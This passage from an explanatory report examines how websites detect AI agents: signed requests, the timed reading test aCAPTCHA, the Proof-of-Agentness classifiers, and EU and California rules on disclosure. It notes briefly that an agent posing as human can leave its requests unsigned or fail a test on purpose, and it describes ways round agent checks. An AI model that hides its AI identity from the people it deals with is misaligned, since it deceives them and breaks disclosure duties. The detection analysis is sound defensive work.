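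A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the text. If the text names the site but not the page, anyone who obtains a copy can reuse the signature for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An operator can also sign the page address, which makes a stolen signature less useful. If a thief takes the private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its list, but sites will accept the thief's signatures until they refresh their stored copies of the list.

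The signature reveals little about the person behind a request. Suppose a fan and a ticket reseller use the same company's agent. The company may sign both customers' requests with the same key, so the ticket seller cannot tell them apart or check whether either approved a purchase. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individuals, because sites could use them to track people, and do not include a way to show that a user authorised an agent.

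A signature also does not prove good conduct. If a site blocks an operator's address, the operator can publish new keys at another address and start again. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, since they designed the system for honest operators that want sites to recognise them from one visit to the next.

### A reading test with a time limit

A person, a scripted bot and an agent could all send requests through software that holds the same key. Some services want to know which of the three sent a request. Moltbook, for example, is a social network for AI agents, where a person could pose as an agent. Earlier tests for such services asked visitors to list prime numbers or decode a string of characters, which a short script can do without a language model.

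*aCAPTCHA*, from March 2026, uses timed reading comprehension. The visitor gets a technical passage of about 500 words and a question with a short answer. A second passage refers back to the first without repeating its answer, using phrases such as "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous", and a third refers to both. The visitor has 15 seconds to answer each question. To pass, the visitor must send web requests, reason about a text and remember earlier rounds, all of which people can do, but not that quickly.

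The security of the test depends on an assumption. If a visitor lacks at least one of these abilities within the time limit τ, then

Pr(the visitor answers correctly within τ) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number. *aCAPTCHA* derives a security theorem from this, but the theorem adds almost nothing, because passing the test is the same thing as solving the problem that the assumption calls hard. Von Ahn and colleagues' proof for CAPTCHAs did more, because it showed that a program that passed their test could also solve a separate problem.

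The researchers ran 20 sessions with Claude Code, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. It typically took 7.1 seconds per round and stayed within the time limit throughout 18 sessions, but it sometimes answered incorrectly. A wrong answer ended the session, so the researchers recorded only 47 of the 60 rounds that 20 complete sessions would have contained. If every session had at least one recorded round, at most 13 reached the third. The test therefore rejected at least seven of the 20 sessions, or 35%, although a newer model might do better.

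The researchers used published reading and typing speeds to calculate the minimum time a person would need, and did not test any people. At 5 tokens a second, an average passage of 682 tokens takes 136 seconds to read, and typing the answer brings the total to about 148 seconds, ten times the limit. Someone who searched the page for a name in the question might be faster, although the relevant facts are spread over several paragraphs to make this difficult. A trial with people would show how often searching works.

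### Language models against scripts

*Proof-of-Agentness*, an October 2026 study by two of the same researchers, tries to distinguish agents from scripted bots. Operators of services built for agents may want to keep out scripts that can submit junk at almost no cost. The study gave eight language models 100 questions about reports of 591 to 1,090 words. One question asked which of two receptors had the higher IC50, a measure of how much of a substance is needed to block a biological process. The report listed the two values, 0.14 and 8.35, among many other measurements.

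The models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly. Two scripts that looked for keywords and simple patterns answered 21% and 4% correctly. A site could widen this gap by requiring three correct answers in a row. If the answers were independent, the better script would pass less than 1% of the time and an average model about 90%.

But the scripts were simple, and the reports came from only 35 templates. An attacker who collected enough of them could have a language model write a better script once, then run it thousands of times without the model. The researchers recommend keeping the templates secret and replacing them periodically.

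The questions were not given to people. A person with a few minutes could probably answer most of them, so without a time limit, a correct answer is evidence against a simple script but not against a person.

The study also tested whether a site could recognise agents without asking them anything. Its dataset contains 720 visits to a copy of a shopping site, where visitors had to add products such as a USB drive or wireless mice to a cart.

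| Visitor | Visits | How they shopped |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people | 72 | By hand, on their own devices |
| Scripted bots | 432 | Six set-ups, including three that posed as people or agents |
| Agents | 216 | Three set-ups, each with a language model choosing the actions |

Four kinds of classifier learned from visits in two of the shopping tasks and then labelled visits from the third. They were right 95.8% of the time on average, and a random forest made no mistakes in 600 visits. All the errors were between bots and agents, so none of the classifiers mislabelled a person. Two of them mistook nearly 50 of the 360 bot visits for agents.

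The 24 human visits in the test came from four participants, so the result for people is weaker than it looks. The classifiers' training data didn't include the shopping task, but it did include the same bots and agents, so the study doesn't show how well the classifiers would recognise a new agent.

### A person with an agent at hand

A person who wants to pass an agent test can have an agent take it. This is the reverse of the relay, in which a machine has a person solve a CAPTCHA. *aCAPTCHA* considers a person assisted by a language model and argues that any human step would take too long. It adds that if the model handles the whole test by itself, an agent has passed and the test has worked.

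The first part of this argument is doubtful. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, the models had median response times of 1.4 to 6.1 seconds, on reports mostly longer than *aCAPTCHA*'s passages. If a chatbot answered that quickly, a person would have about 9 to 14 seconds to copy the passage into it and copy the answer back. A practised person might manage that, and a small program that did the copying would make it easy.

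The second part is true by definition, but it doesn't help a service that wants to keep people out, because the agent's owner can take over after the agent has passed and type every post. The test shows that a model took part during the test, so a site would have to repeat it to learn anything about the rest of the visit.

*Proof-of-Agentness* seeks evidence only that a language model took part in an interaction, so a person who pastes in a model's answer is less of a problem for it. The researchers acknowledge that a visitor could use a model to pass and then continue with a script. A challenge used about 1,650 tokens on average. If the site then allows 1,000 requests, that is fewer than two tokens per request, so the check would barely raise the cost of sending junk. More frequent checks would raise it further, but they would also raise costs for honest agents.

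### Why a missing signature shows nothing

A valid signature or a passed agent test is evidence that a machine took part, but a missing signature or a failed test is not evidence that the sender is a person. An agent posing as human will not sign its requests, and it can deliberately fail a reading test by waiting 20 seconds. Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, not even whether the sender is trying to avoid detection.

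A site also cannot treat a missing signature as suspicious, because people browsing by hand have no reason to sign their requests as bots. An unsigned request could therefore come from a person or an agent. By contrast, a visitor without a personhood credential will stand out if most people come to hold one.

Widespread signing can even make the remaining agents harder to identify, because each flag becomes weaker evidence. In the earlier example of 10,000 sign-ups, a test flagged 90% of agents and 2% of people, and about 70% of those it flagged were agents. If 400 of the 500 agents now sign their requests, the test has to examine only the other 9,600 visitors. It flags 90 agents and 190 people, so only 32% of those flagged are agents. The test wrongly flags no more people than before, and the 400 agents that sign avoid it altogether.

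### Duties to disclose

Laws can require agents to identify themselves even when their operators would rather they didn't. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the duty applies when an AI system communicates directly with people in a genuine two-way exchange, but not when machines communicate with each other.

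The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI agents among the products the rules can cover. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the draft required an agent to identify itself both to its user and to other people it interacts with.

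California's law is narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in the state about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying or selling something or to influence their vote, according to CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025). A bot that discloses what it is does not break this law. LegiList's *AB 410* (2025) adds that a "bot" is an automated account where a person is responsible for almost none of the actions or posts. An account shared by a person and an agent may therefore not count as a bot.

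A bill called AB 410 would have gone further than the law now in force. According to BillTrack50's *CA AB410* (2025), it would have required bots to disclose what they are at first contact and to answer questions about it truthfully. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that the state Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2 in June 2025, but that a Senate committee held it back that August.

The table applies the two laws to four cases. These are plain readings of the rules, and a court might decide differently.

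| Case | EU duty to disclose? | California duty to disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent buys a ticket from an automated shop | No, since no person is on the other side | No, unless it deceives a person |
| An agent bargains with a private seller by message | Yes | Only if it is meant to deceive the seller |
| An agent fills in a paid survey | Probably not, since there is no two-way exchange | Probably not |
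| An automated account poses as a voter and argues with people about a candidate | Yes | Yes, if it is meant to deceive them and influence their votes |

Neither law clearly covers surveys, which are among the cases where a verifier most needs to know whether a person answered. A survey firm can ban agents in its terms, but it would still have to detect them.

### Operators who ignore the rules

National authorities enforce most of the EU rule, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for some systems, including those whose provider also made the underlying model. The duty is four months old, and the Commission's guidance reports no fines under it so far.

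The rule will probably most affect large companies that sell agents under their own names, because authorities know who they are. Someone who builds an agent from a freely downloadable model can leave out the disclosure. An authority would first have to discover that the account was automated, then find the person running it, who might be in another country.

Voluntary rules also work only on agents that follow them. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose a file listing what agents may do on a site. It might allow an agent to post up to ten times an hour, or require "bot" at the end of its username. They expect many agents to comply, as the main search engines do with robots.txt, and say sites could then focus on detecting and blocking the rest.

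A website must decide within seconds, but an authority can examine months of activity and may be able to obtain payment records, so it could build a case from evidence too weak to block a single visit. Detection can also deter a known company without being very reliable, since a 1% chance of a €15 million fine is an expected loss of €150,000. But fines won't deter an operator whom nobody can trace, however good the detection is.
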